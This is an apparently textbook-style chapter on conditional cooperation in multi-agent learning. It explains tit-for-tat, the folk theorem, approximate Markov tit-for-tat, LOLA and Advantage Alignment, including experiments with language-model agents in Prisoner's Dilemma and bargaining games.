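Even for an owner who cares only about the total reward, full sharing may not be the best way to raise it. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Clean Up and varied which agents shared rewards. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more in total than a single team of six, even though agents on different teams had no stake in each other's rewards. The single team usually had four agents cleaning and two picking apples. With smaller teams, the six agents tended to settle on two cleaning and four picking, which left more agents to collect the apples that grew.

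With three teams of two, one team sometimes did no cleaning and relied on the other two to do it. This doesn't matter if all three teams have the same owner, but if each team had its own, the owners of the two teams that cleaned would have reason to complain.

In another experiment by the same researchers, 30 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could see which team each partner belonged to. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2, 5 or 10. When the benefit was 5 or 10, populations divided into teams earned about as much as a population that shared all rewards, because agents cooperated even with members of other teams. When the benefit was 2, agents in teams of six cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else. All the agents had learned together, so an owner can't infer from these results how they would treat a selfish newcomer.

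In the 2023 experiments, which put all the agents in Clean Up on one team, teams of two and four did best. With four agents, two cleaned different halves of the river while the other two picked apples. With six agents, three cleaned, but two of them tended to cover the same stretch of the river. The average reward of a large team depends little on what any one member does, so each agent has more trouble learning which work is useful.

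More recent results show that the best amount of sharing depends on the game. Across the nine games that Guo and colleagues tested, full sharing gave the highest average return in five. In the other four, including Clean Up, agents did best when they gave a co-player's reward half the weight of their own. The case for full sharing was strongest in Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when one agent gives it to another. Returns were 105 without sharing, 342 when co-players' rewards had three quarters of the weight of an agent's own, and 505 with full sharing. An agent that gives a token away depends on others to give something back, and they seem much less likely to do so if they are even partly selfish.

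The learning algorithm also matters. Morri and colleagues tested QMIX, a method that learns from the total reward and estimates each agent's contribution to it. When QMIX agents played each other, they failed to reach the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. Morri and colleagues' own cooperative agents reached it in all three games, although each saw only its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding up the rewards makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does, so the shared objective can't explain QMIX's failure. In CleanUp-Lite, QMIX agents earned a high total reward but divided it very unequally.

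A single owner still wants a high total reward, but it can train its agents in small teams, or give co-players' rewards less weight, if that produces a higher total in the end.

### When the co-players are people

A shared reward may be the better tool when an agent's co-players are people whose welfare matters to its owner. A city that runs self-driving buses, for example, should care about delays to other drivers as well as its own passengers. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent's effect on unfamiliar co-players may indicate how it would affect people. By that measure, team-trained agents usually did more good than selfish ones. The main exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the team-trained agents had not learned the task properly and so were poor partners, however much they valued the others' rewards.

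People may also need a partner who is willing to take the first risk. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that groups of people in experiments often fail to reach the better equilibrium of games like Stag Hunt, and that adding artificial agents can help them coordinate. An agent that reliably hunts the stag could show people that doing so is safe, and its owner would share in the gain.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, people's gains would come out of the owner's payoff. A public body might accept some loss so that people do better, as they did against Sunder and colleagues' prosocial negotiators, but a company competing with those people probably wouldn't. Even a generous owner may not want to reward people who exploit its agent as much as people who cooperate with it. The agent then has to treat the two groups differently, but a policy trained on shared reward can still supply its cooperative behaviour.

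## How does conditional cooperation work?

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. It requires a game with more than one move, so that each agent can respond to the other's earlier actions.

### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, became famous by winning two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both tournaments. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63. Each program played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were those of the running example, except that a lone defector got 5 instead of 4.

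Axelrod thought tit for tat won his tournaments because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does, and is easy to understand. It never outscores its partner in a match, since it never defects more often. It wins tournaments because both players tend to score well in its matches.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving programs from the second tournament running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. As a result, the programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, strategies tuned by a learning algorithm took most of the top places,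 and tit-for-tat did not make the top 16. These leaders also cooperated with one another, but they seem to have gained by exploiting weaker programs. No strategy is best against every possible field. For example, if every opponent ignored previous moves, the best strategy would be to defect every time.

### How much the future has to matter

Conditional cooperation works only if players care enough about later rounds. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 is worth δ if it comes one round later, δ² if two rounds later, and so on. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice between these interpretations makes little difference to the mathematics.

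The calculation is simplest for a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever. Suppose both players in the running example use it. If neither ever defects, each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 4 in that round. The partner then defects forever, so the best the player can do is to defect as well and get 1 in every later round:

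4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so

δ ≥ 1/3.

The players in this example do not need a long relationship, since a game that continues with probability 1/3 lasts only one and a half rounds on average. They need a longer one when mutual cooperation is less of an improvement over mutual defection. In general, the continuation probability δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), so if mutual defection gave each player 2.5 instead of 1, δ would have to be at least 2/3.

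Tit-for-tat has the same threshold of 1/3 in the running example. A player who cooperates gives up 1 now and gains 3 in the next round, when its tit-for-tat partner cooperates in return, so cooperating is worthwhile if 3δ is at least 1. The arithmetic is the same as in a single round, where a player had to put a weight of at least 1/3 on the other's payoff before it would cooperate. An agent trained on shared reward values the 3 it gives away because its training signal includes the other player's payoff, whereas a selfish agent facing tit-for-tat values it because its partner will return the favor.

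### An equilibrium with the original payoffs

Conditional cooperation makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the repeated game, even though each round keeps the payoffs in the original table and both players still want only their own payoffs. Training on shared reward does not achieve this, because an agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner a reason to defect in every round, however many rounds there are.

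Repetition changes the game, as shared reward does. But if two owners' agents will keep meeting, the owners are already in the repeated game, and nobody has to persuade them to value each other's gains. If the agents will meet only once, conditional cooperation can't help.

The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because a defector cannot be punished afterward. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, assumes that each player is certain of the other's rationality. If one player thinks the other might be following tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end. People in long games of known length do cooperate until the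 last few rounds.

Grim trigger illustrates a much more general result, the folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s. According to the theorem, players can sustain any outcome as an equilibrium of the repeated game if it gives each of them, on average, at least the worst payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the running example this payoff is 1, because a player facing constant defection can always defect too. Binmore's conditions are that the players are patient, expect to go on dealing with each other, and can monitor each other without much effort. He gives the example of diamond traders in Antwerp, who hand each other stones to examine without written contracts. If the others suspect a trader of cheating, they shut that trader out of the market from then on.

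Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it, because the theorem also allows bad outcomes. Constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players are patient enough, there is also an equilibrium in which one always cooperates and the other defects in every second round. They average 1.5 and 3.5 respectively, and the first player accepts this because mutual defection would yield only 1.

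Some equilibria also depend on threats that a player may not want to carry out. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, since neither can do better than cooperating throughout. But if one of them defects once anyway, the other retaliates under tit-for-tat, after which they take turns defecting and average 2 each. If δ is above 1/3, the wronged player would do better to overlook the defection and go back to getting 3. Grim trigger avoids this problem because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping, but a single defection ends cooperation permanently.

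Repetition also helps language-model agents cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that models averaged 7% of the gain from full cooperation in one-move dilemmas, and 59% when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time and a record of the last three rounds. The reasons the models gave for their choices were mostly about their own payoffs. The researchers then simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best. The average rose to 99% with repetition, while cooperation fell almost to nothing without it.

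### The owners' choice of agent, again

When each owner chose between shared and individual reward for its agent, the owners again faced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose instead that each owner chooses between a tit-for-tat agent and one that always defects, and that the agents play ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout and earn 30 each, while two defectors earn 10 each. If a tit-for-tat agent meets a defector, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13.

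| | Column sends tit-for-tat | Column sends a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Row sends tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| **Row sends a defector** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a Stag Hunt. An owner who expects the other to send tit-for-tat does best to send it too, because that earns 30 instead of 13. There is no greed left and only a little fear, since tit-for-tat earns 9 against a defector and a second defector would earn 10. If p is the probability that the other owner sends tit-for-tat, sending it is better when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 13p + 10(1 − p), or p > 1/18, so a 6% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough.

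If everyone knows that there will be exactly ten rounds, an owner can do better with an agent that the table leaves out, one that follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. This agent earns 31 against tit-for-tat, and backward induction then extends defection to earlier rounds. The owners can avoid this if the game has no fixed end. Suppose it continues after each round with probability 0.9, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. The expected payoffs are then the same as those in the table, and no strategy earns more than 30 on average against tit-for-tat.

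The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the same point with slightly different payoffs in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). His players either use a trigger strategy or always defect, and there is a 60% chance of another round. He concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the Stag Hunt instead of solving it. Players then need some trust in each other. This is a great improvement for the owners, because a small amount of trust is enough in the ten-round game.

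### Tit-for-tat in a world without a "cooperate" button

Tit-for-tat is easy to program when each move is plainly cooperation or defection. In games such as Coins, an agent sees its partner take a step to the left and has to work out whether that was a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that can do this. They call the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, because it carries tit-for-tat over to Markov games using approximate, learned policies. It has five steps:

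1. Before the agent meets anyone, its designer trains one pair of policies on the sum of both players' rewards and another pair on individual rewards. The summed reward produces a cooperative policy for each side, and the individual rewards produce a defecting one.
2. During the game, the agent starts by following its cooperative policy. At each step it compares its partner's action with the action that the partner's cooperative policy would have chosen.
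3. If the two differ, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations begin with the partner's real action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its "debit", an estimate of what it gained by deviating.
4. The agent adds up the debits and keeps cooperating as long as the total stays below a threshold.
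5. When the total passes the threshold, the agent uses more simulations to find how many steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than it had gained. It follows its defecting policy for that long, then clears the debt and cooperates again.

In the running example, a partner who defects gains 1, then loses 2 in each round of punishment because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the weight on the next round is above 1/2, one round of punishment is enough. At a weight of 0.4, the agent needs to punish for two rounds, which makes the partner's weighted loss 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.12, more than the 1 it gained. At 1/3 or below, no punishment is long enough to outweigh the gain.

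Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version of this, based on what the partner would lose if both players switched from cooperating to defecting for good. If, at every state of the game, this loss is greater than the most the partner could ever gain from a single deviation, divided by the weight on the next step, then a partner who knows everything about the agent does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. In the running example, the loss is 2/(1 − δ) and the gain is 1, so the condition is 2/(1 − δ) > 1/δ. This simplifies to δ > 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

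The proof assumes that the agent has exact policies and estimates gains without error. It also assumes that any cooperative policy for one player works well with any cooperative policy for the other. Agents with private conventions, such as the separately trained Hanabi teams, would violate this last assumption.

### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, played on a five-by-five board, and in a version of the video game Pong. In their Pong, a player who scores gets a reward of 1 and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. Policies trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth, while policies trained on individual reward played to win every point.

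The table uses the three measures from the good-partner standard: what a strategy earns with a copy of itself (SelfMatch), how it does against a defector compared with what it would earn by also defecting (Safety), and what its partner gains by cooperating (IncentC).

| | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
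| **Pure cooperation** | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| **Pure defection** | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| **Conditional agent** | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, the conditional agent kept most of the benefit of cooperation, lost much less to defectors than the pure cooperator did, and was the only one that gave its partner a reason to cooperate. The Pong figures are less certain. The full match results in the same paper imply a Safety of about −4 and an IncentC of about 0, which would mean a partner gained nothing by cooperating. When the two researchers retested the same trained policies in a later paper, they got a Safety of −5.2 and an IncentC of 2.6.

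Grim trigger did no better than pure defection because it switched permanently to its defecting policy as soon as its partner did anything that its own cooperative model would not have done. Two cooperative agents in Coins may take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger treated this harmless difference as a defection. The conditional agent instead looks at how much its partner gained, which is close to nothing for a different route to the same coin.

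The Coins results also show what two owners would face if they chose between these agents.

| | Column sends the conditional agent | Column sends a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Row sends the conditional agent** | 63, 63 | −14, 32 |
| **Row sends a selfish agent** | 32, −14 | 2, 2 |

This game is also a Stag Hunt, so the pattern from the ten-round match holds even when agents have to learn what cooperation is. With pure cooperators in place of conditional agents, it would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish agent earned 109 against a pure cooperator, while a second cooperator would earn 68. But the conditional agent is a riskier choice here than tit-for-tat was. Sending it is the better choice for an owner only if the chance of meeting another one is above 16/47, or about 34%. A selfish agent also earns 32 against a conditional agent, far more than the 2 it would get from another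 selfish agent. The conditional agent returns to cooperating after each punishment, so an opponent that never learns exploits it again every time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

An opponent that learns is a better test of whether punishment works. In another Coins experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's strategy and trained a new, selfish agent from scratch against it. The new agent learned to grab every coin against a pure cooperator. It learned the same against a defector, but more slowly, because the defector left it few coins to practise on. Against the conditional agent, it learned to cooperate, although nobody had told it about the punishment rule or rewarded it for helping. Both players ended up with more, so an owner who cares only about its own payoff would have done better with the conditional agent than with a selfish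 one. The researchers tried to repeat this in Pong, but the training was unstable.

### What shared reward is still for

The conditional agent depends on shared reward in two ways. Training on the sum of both players' rewards teaches it how to cooperate, a skill that selfish training never produces in a game like Pong. The resulting policies also give it a baseline for judging its partner, since a debit is what the partner gains compared with acting cooperatively. Selfish training seldom finds reciprocity, so Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote the rule for switching between policies by hand.

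Most objections to shared reward don't apply when it is used this way. The owner trains both sides in its own simulator, so it doesn't need the other owner's agreement. The deployed agent uses the summed reward to work out what the two sides could achieve together, and does its part only as long as its partner does the same.

But the owner still has to know the other side's payoffs well enough to simulate them, and still has to decide what to add up, this time to define cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximising the total payoff, which they consider natural in symmetric games and possibly wrong elsewhere. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* tested pairs of conditional agents with different definitions. In its version of Coins, the players maximise the total by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more from this. An agent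 trained to care about equality as well as the total expects the worse-off player to take some extra coins alone. An agent trained only on the total treated some of these actions as defection and punished its partner, although both were trying to be fair.

The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable definitions. Before punishing its partner, an agent checks whether the partner is following another definition on the list, and if so it may switch to that one. Cooperation improved greatly, even when only one of the two agents was flexible. But an agent that accepts either definition ends up following the one its partner prefers if the partner accepts no other, so owners have a reason to use agents that accept only their owner's preferred definition.

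### Judging a partner by results

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to see everything its partner does and run many simulations at each step. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, the same two researchers propose a much simpler rule: an agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold lies between what the agent would average with a cooperative partner and what it would average if it cooperated with a defector:

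threshold = (1 − α) × (average with a cooperator) + α × (average with a defector),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the running example the two averages are 3 and 0, so an α of 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.4. Suppose the players cooperate for ten rounds and the partner then starts defecting. The agent's average falls to 2.73, then 2.5, then 2.31, and after the third defection it stops cooperating. It needs good rounds to bring its average back up. A partner can speed this up by cooperating while the agent is still defecting, which the researchers compare to giving flowers as an apology.

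An agent that cooperates only while its average reward stays above a threshold has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner cooperates, both players get the average that two cooperators would get. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The second guarantee doesn't cover a partner that defects but keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.4, the partner could defect in slightly less than one round in five and average almost 3.2 instead of 3. It could also cooperate for a long time and then defect repeatedly. After 100 rounds of cooperation, it would take 25 defections in a row to bring the agent's average down to the threshold.

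The rule suits games in which the players cannot see each other. In one such game, Fishery, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it and a mature one is worth 3, so an agent that lets a young fish go gives up 1 and offers its partner 3, as in the running example. Each agent can tell from its own catch whether mature fish are arriving. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. As before, the cooperative policy came from training on the summed reward, but during the game the agent does not need to know its partner's gains, which a rival firm would probably keep secret.

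The researchers compared the two kinds of conditional agent in Pong and in a riskier version. In risky Pong, a player who concedes a point has a one in ten chance of losing 20, instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same.

| | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Risky Pong: Safety | Risky Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure cooperation** | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
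| **Judges by its own rewards** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Judges by the partner's actions** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent did at least as well on every measure. In risky Pong, the simpler agent's partner could score several times before that agent lost anything, and within 1,000 steps a selfish partner did better by defecting. The agent that judged actions was hardly affected, because it responded to each shot's expected loss.

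People also choose between judging conduct and judging results. In an experiment the researchers describe, one person chose between two dice to decide how to split some money with a partner. One die usually produced an even split and the other an unfair one. The choice of die is better evidence about the person than the roll, but participants judged largely by the roll. The researchers think artificial agents will need to combine both kinds of evidence.

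The guarantees for judging by results also require that players can recover from mistakes, meaning that their long-run rewards don't depend on where they start. In Harvest, a stripped patch never grows back, so an agent that waits for its average reward to fall may respond only after the orchard is bare.

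## Can agents learn conditional cooperation by themselves?

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote a rule for reciprocity by hand, but other researchers have tried to get agents to learn reciprocity by changing how the agents learn, what they are rewarded for, or whom they practise with.

### Why selfish training drifts to defection

Cooperating costs a player 1 in the running example, so it pays only if the other player returns the favour, which is worth 3. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability c after the player has cooperated, and with probability d after the player has defected. Cooperating now raises the player's expected payoff in the next round by 3(c − d), so it is worthwhile when

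3δ(c − d) > 1,

where δ is the weight on the next round. Tit-for-tat has c = 1 and d = 0, which gives the familiar threshold of 1/3. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so its c and d are about equal. Its partner learns that cooperating brings nothing in return and starts to defect. The agent learns the same about its partner, and once both always defect, neither finds out what a reciprocating partner would have done.

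Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported in 1996 that small neural networks learned greedy strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same with newer training methods. In their version of the game, each player scored −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of selfish learners ended with an average of −1.98 a round.

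Language models begin with human habits of cooperation learned from text, but the ones Piche and colleagues tested lost them in training. The team used models of four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and labelled the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above that of mutual defection and fell to it as the model trained on its own reward. In two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves.

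### Learning with an eye to the other's learning

A selfish learner of this kind is called naive because it treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, LOLA, that drops this assumption. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected reward. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

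V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the co-player would take next to increase its own reward. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can steer what its co-player learns.

The condition for worthwhile cooperation explains why this favours reciprocity. Let c and d now describe the agent's own responses. If 3δ(c − d) is above 1, the co-player's next learning step will move it towards cooperation, and the agent gains 3 each time the co-player cooperates. A LOLA learner takes this benefit into account, unlike a naive learner, so it has a selfish reason to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection.

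In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA learners earned an average reward of −1.06 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, close to the best joint result. They played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, though nobody had programmed them to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the result in a discussion of surprising strategies that learning agents have discovered.

| | Column learns naively | Column uses LOLA |
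|---|---|---|
| **Row learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An owner choosing between these methods does better with LOLA whatever the other owner chooses, which is the reverse of the choice between shared and individual reward. But the table covers only two learning methods, and Foerster and colleagues warn that an adversary searching more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA.

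To calculate the co-player's next learning step, a LOLA agent also needs the co-player's payoffs and the parameters of its policy. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the real policy with an estimate based on the co-player's behaviour, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour in Coins fell from about 80% to about 60%. An agent that ignored colour would get 50%.

LOLA also assumes a naive co-player, so two LOLA learners model each other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

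### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. Their method relies on a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage, which measures how much better things turned out for a player than that player could have expected. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for its co-player's. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if A₁(t) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

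A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t).

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. The number γ, just below 1, sets how quickly older rounds lose weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Training favours actions that help the co-player if the agent has done well (a positive sum) and actions that hurt the co-player if it has done badly (a negative sum).

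The running example shows how this produces tit-for-tat. Suppose both players still choose at random, so each expects 2 a round. An agent that cooperates then expects 1.5 for itself and 3.5 for its co-player, which gives advantages of −0.5 and +1.5. The table shows the resulting push towards cooperation in the second round, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. A negative number is a push towards defection.

| What happened in the first round | Agent's advantage in that round | Individual reward | Shared reward | Advantage Alignment |
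|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.7 |
| **Only the co-player cooperated** | +2 | −0.5 | +1 | +1.9 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | −2 | −0.5 | +1 | −2.9 |
| **Both defected** | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | −1.7 |

Individual reward always pushes the agent towards defection and shared reward always pushes it towards cooperation, while Advantage Alignment pushes it to copy its co-player's last move. Shared reward adds the co-player's advantage with a fixed weight of 1, but in Advantage Alignment the weight depends on how well the agent has done so far and can be negative.

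Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the co-player tries to maximise its own reward and that it chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from that action. They also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term has a similar form. In their experiments, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

They also prove that the extra term vanishes when the players are already in equilibrium, which they present as a strength because training won't disturb a good equilibrium. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the extra term can't move agents out of it once they have fully settled there. Training therefore has to establish reciprocity while the agents still vary their behaviour.

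### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game where agents trained on summed reward had lost heavily to selfish ones. The table gives points per round, with the row player's score first.

| | Column uses Advantage Alignment | Column is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses Advantage Alignment** | 41.6, 41.6 | 26.2, 30.0 |
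| **Row is selfish** | 30.0, 26.2 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The choice between these agents is a Stag Hunt for their two owners. An owner does better by sending the reciprocal agent if the other owner has more than about a 10% chance of sending one too. If the other owner doesn't, the owner who sent it loses only 1.3 points a round, compared with 10 for an owner who sends an agent trained on summed reward.

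These agents score lower among cooperators than pairs trained on summed reward, which earned 49.9 each. Most of the difference comes from two failed training runs out of eight, in which the agents became as greedy as selfish ones. If those two runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues found that in the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate its text no longer matched those used in training, which led to bad updates and garbled output. So the cause may be technical rather than a flaw in the idea of reciprocity.

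The successful agents punished greedy partners and forgave them. In one recorded game, an agent responded to a greedy claim by claiming too much itself, then went back to sharing once its partner did. The successful agents were also somewhat opportunistic. When they played against agents trained on summed reward, they earned 44.9 and their partners earned 37.1.

As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the reciprocal agents and checked whether new selfish agents, trained against them, could learn to exploit them. The new agents learned to cooperate instead, because no other strategy gave them a higher reward. With the same kind of training, selfish agents had learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

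Reciprocity depended on more than the extra term. Piche and colleagues also had agents play against earlier versions of themselves, and compared games that shared the same random events so that luck affected the results less. The table shows average rewards with one part removed at a time, using three training runs for each version.

| | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
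|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **No earlier versions** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **No comparison of matched games** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **No Advantage Alignment term** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The strength of the extra term, β, must also be chosen carefully. Agents become greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large, they can make the term positive through a run of bad results for themselves and harm to their co-player, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

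An untrained model that was only instructed to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in either bargaining game.

It is unclear how widely the method works. When Piche and colleagues applied it to another model, Olmo3 7B, using the settings they chose for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* left the original small-network version out of a tournament because it failed a reproduction check. Piche's team includes several of the method's inventors, so their results with language models aren't independent confirmation.

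### Does this bring back the assumption that critics reject?

Training with Advantage Alignment requires the co-player's advantages, which depend on its rewards. Morri and colleagues objected that access to a co-player's rewards is often unrealistic and builds extra cooperation into the setting.

The complaint about access to the co-player's rewards still applies, as it did to Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent. If a delivery company wrongly believes that its competitor minds late deliveries more than lost customers, its agent may learn punishments that barely hurt the competitor and favours that barely help it. But the owner needs this information only during training. The trained agent acts on what it can observe, and in Trust-and-Split it never saw its co-player's hand before making a claim.

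The complaint about built-in cooperation is much weaker against Advantage Alignment. Training on shared reward makes the other side's gains part of the agent's goal. Advantage Alignment instead uses those gains to work out how to reward and punish the other side, and the same information makes the agent harsher after bad treatment. The other agent's owner doesn't have to agree to anything or train that agent in the same way.

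Exaggerated rewards also do less damage here than when rewards are summed. If an owner overstates its rewards tenfold, the whole extra term grows tenfold, increasing punishments as well as favours. The exaggeration could still disrupt training, as too large a β does.

The method becomes less precise, however, with more than two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula by adding one term for each co-player. Every term uses the same record of how well the agent has done overall, so when one co-player cheats the agent, the agent learns to hurt the others too.

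### Reciprocity from the agent's own reward

Morri and colleagues avoid the need for the co-player's rewards. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, builds on their unconditional cooperator, which predicts its co-player's replies and adds what it would earn if the two players swapped places. The agent bases its predictions on a summary of the co-player's past behaviour. It calculates both parts with a single value function Q, which estimates the agent's future reward from its own action and its co-player's, in that order:

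cooperative value = Q(own action, co-player's action) + α × Q(predicted reply, own action).

The adversarial value is the same formula with a minus sign. In one round of the running example with α = 1, if the prediction is right, it equals the agent's reward minus its co-player's: 4 for exploiting a cooperator, −4 for being exploited, and 0 when both make the same move. An agent that follows the adversarial value is harsher than a selfish one, since it will accept a loss of 1 to make its co-player lose 2.

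The agent learns one policy from each value and switches between them. At every step, it compares the value of what its co-player did with the value it would expect if the co-player followed the agent's cooperative policy. In a single round of the running example, a defection against a cooperating agent falls short of the expected value by 3. The agent adds up these shortfalls. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows its adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. With a threshold of 5, two defections would trigger the adversarial policy.

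The total can't fall below zero, so a co-player can't build up credit with this agent, whereas it could with one that judges its partner by average reward.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a standard selfish learner that did badly against another learner of the same type. The table gives the pair's combined reward per round. One version of the agent learned its two policies beforehand in self-play, and the other learned them while playing.

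| | Two standard learners | With an agent trained beforehand | With an agent learning as it plays | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair can reach a combined reward of 5.99 only if both players cooperate almost all the time, so each owner gets about 3. The version of the agent that always cooperated had earned its owner 0.7. The selfish learner cooperated because it was still learning and found that defection led to punishment. A co-player that had stopped learning wouldn't change its behaviour, although the switching rule would still limit the agent's losses.

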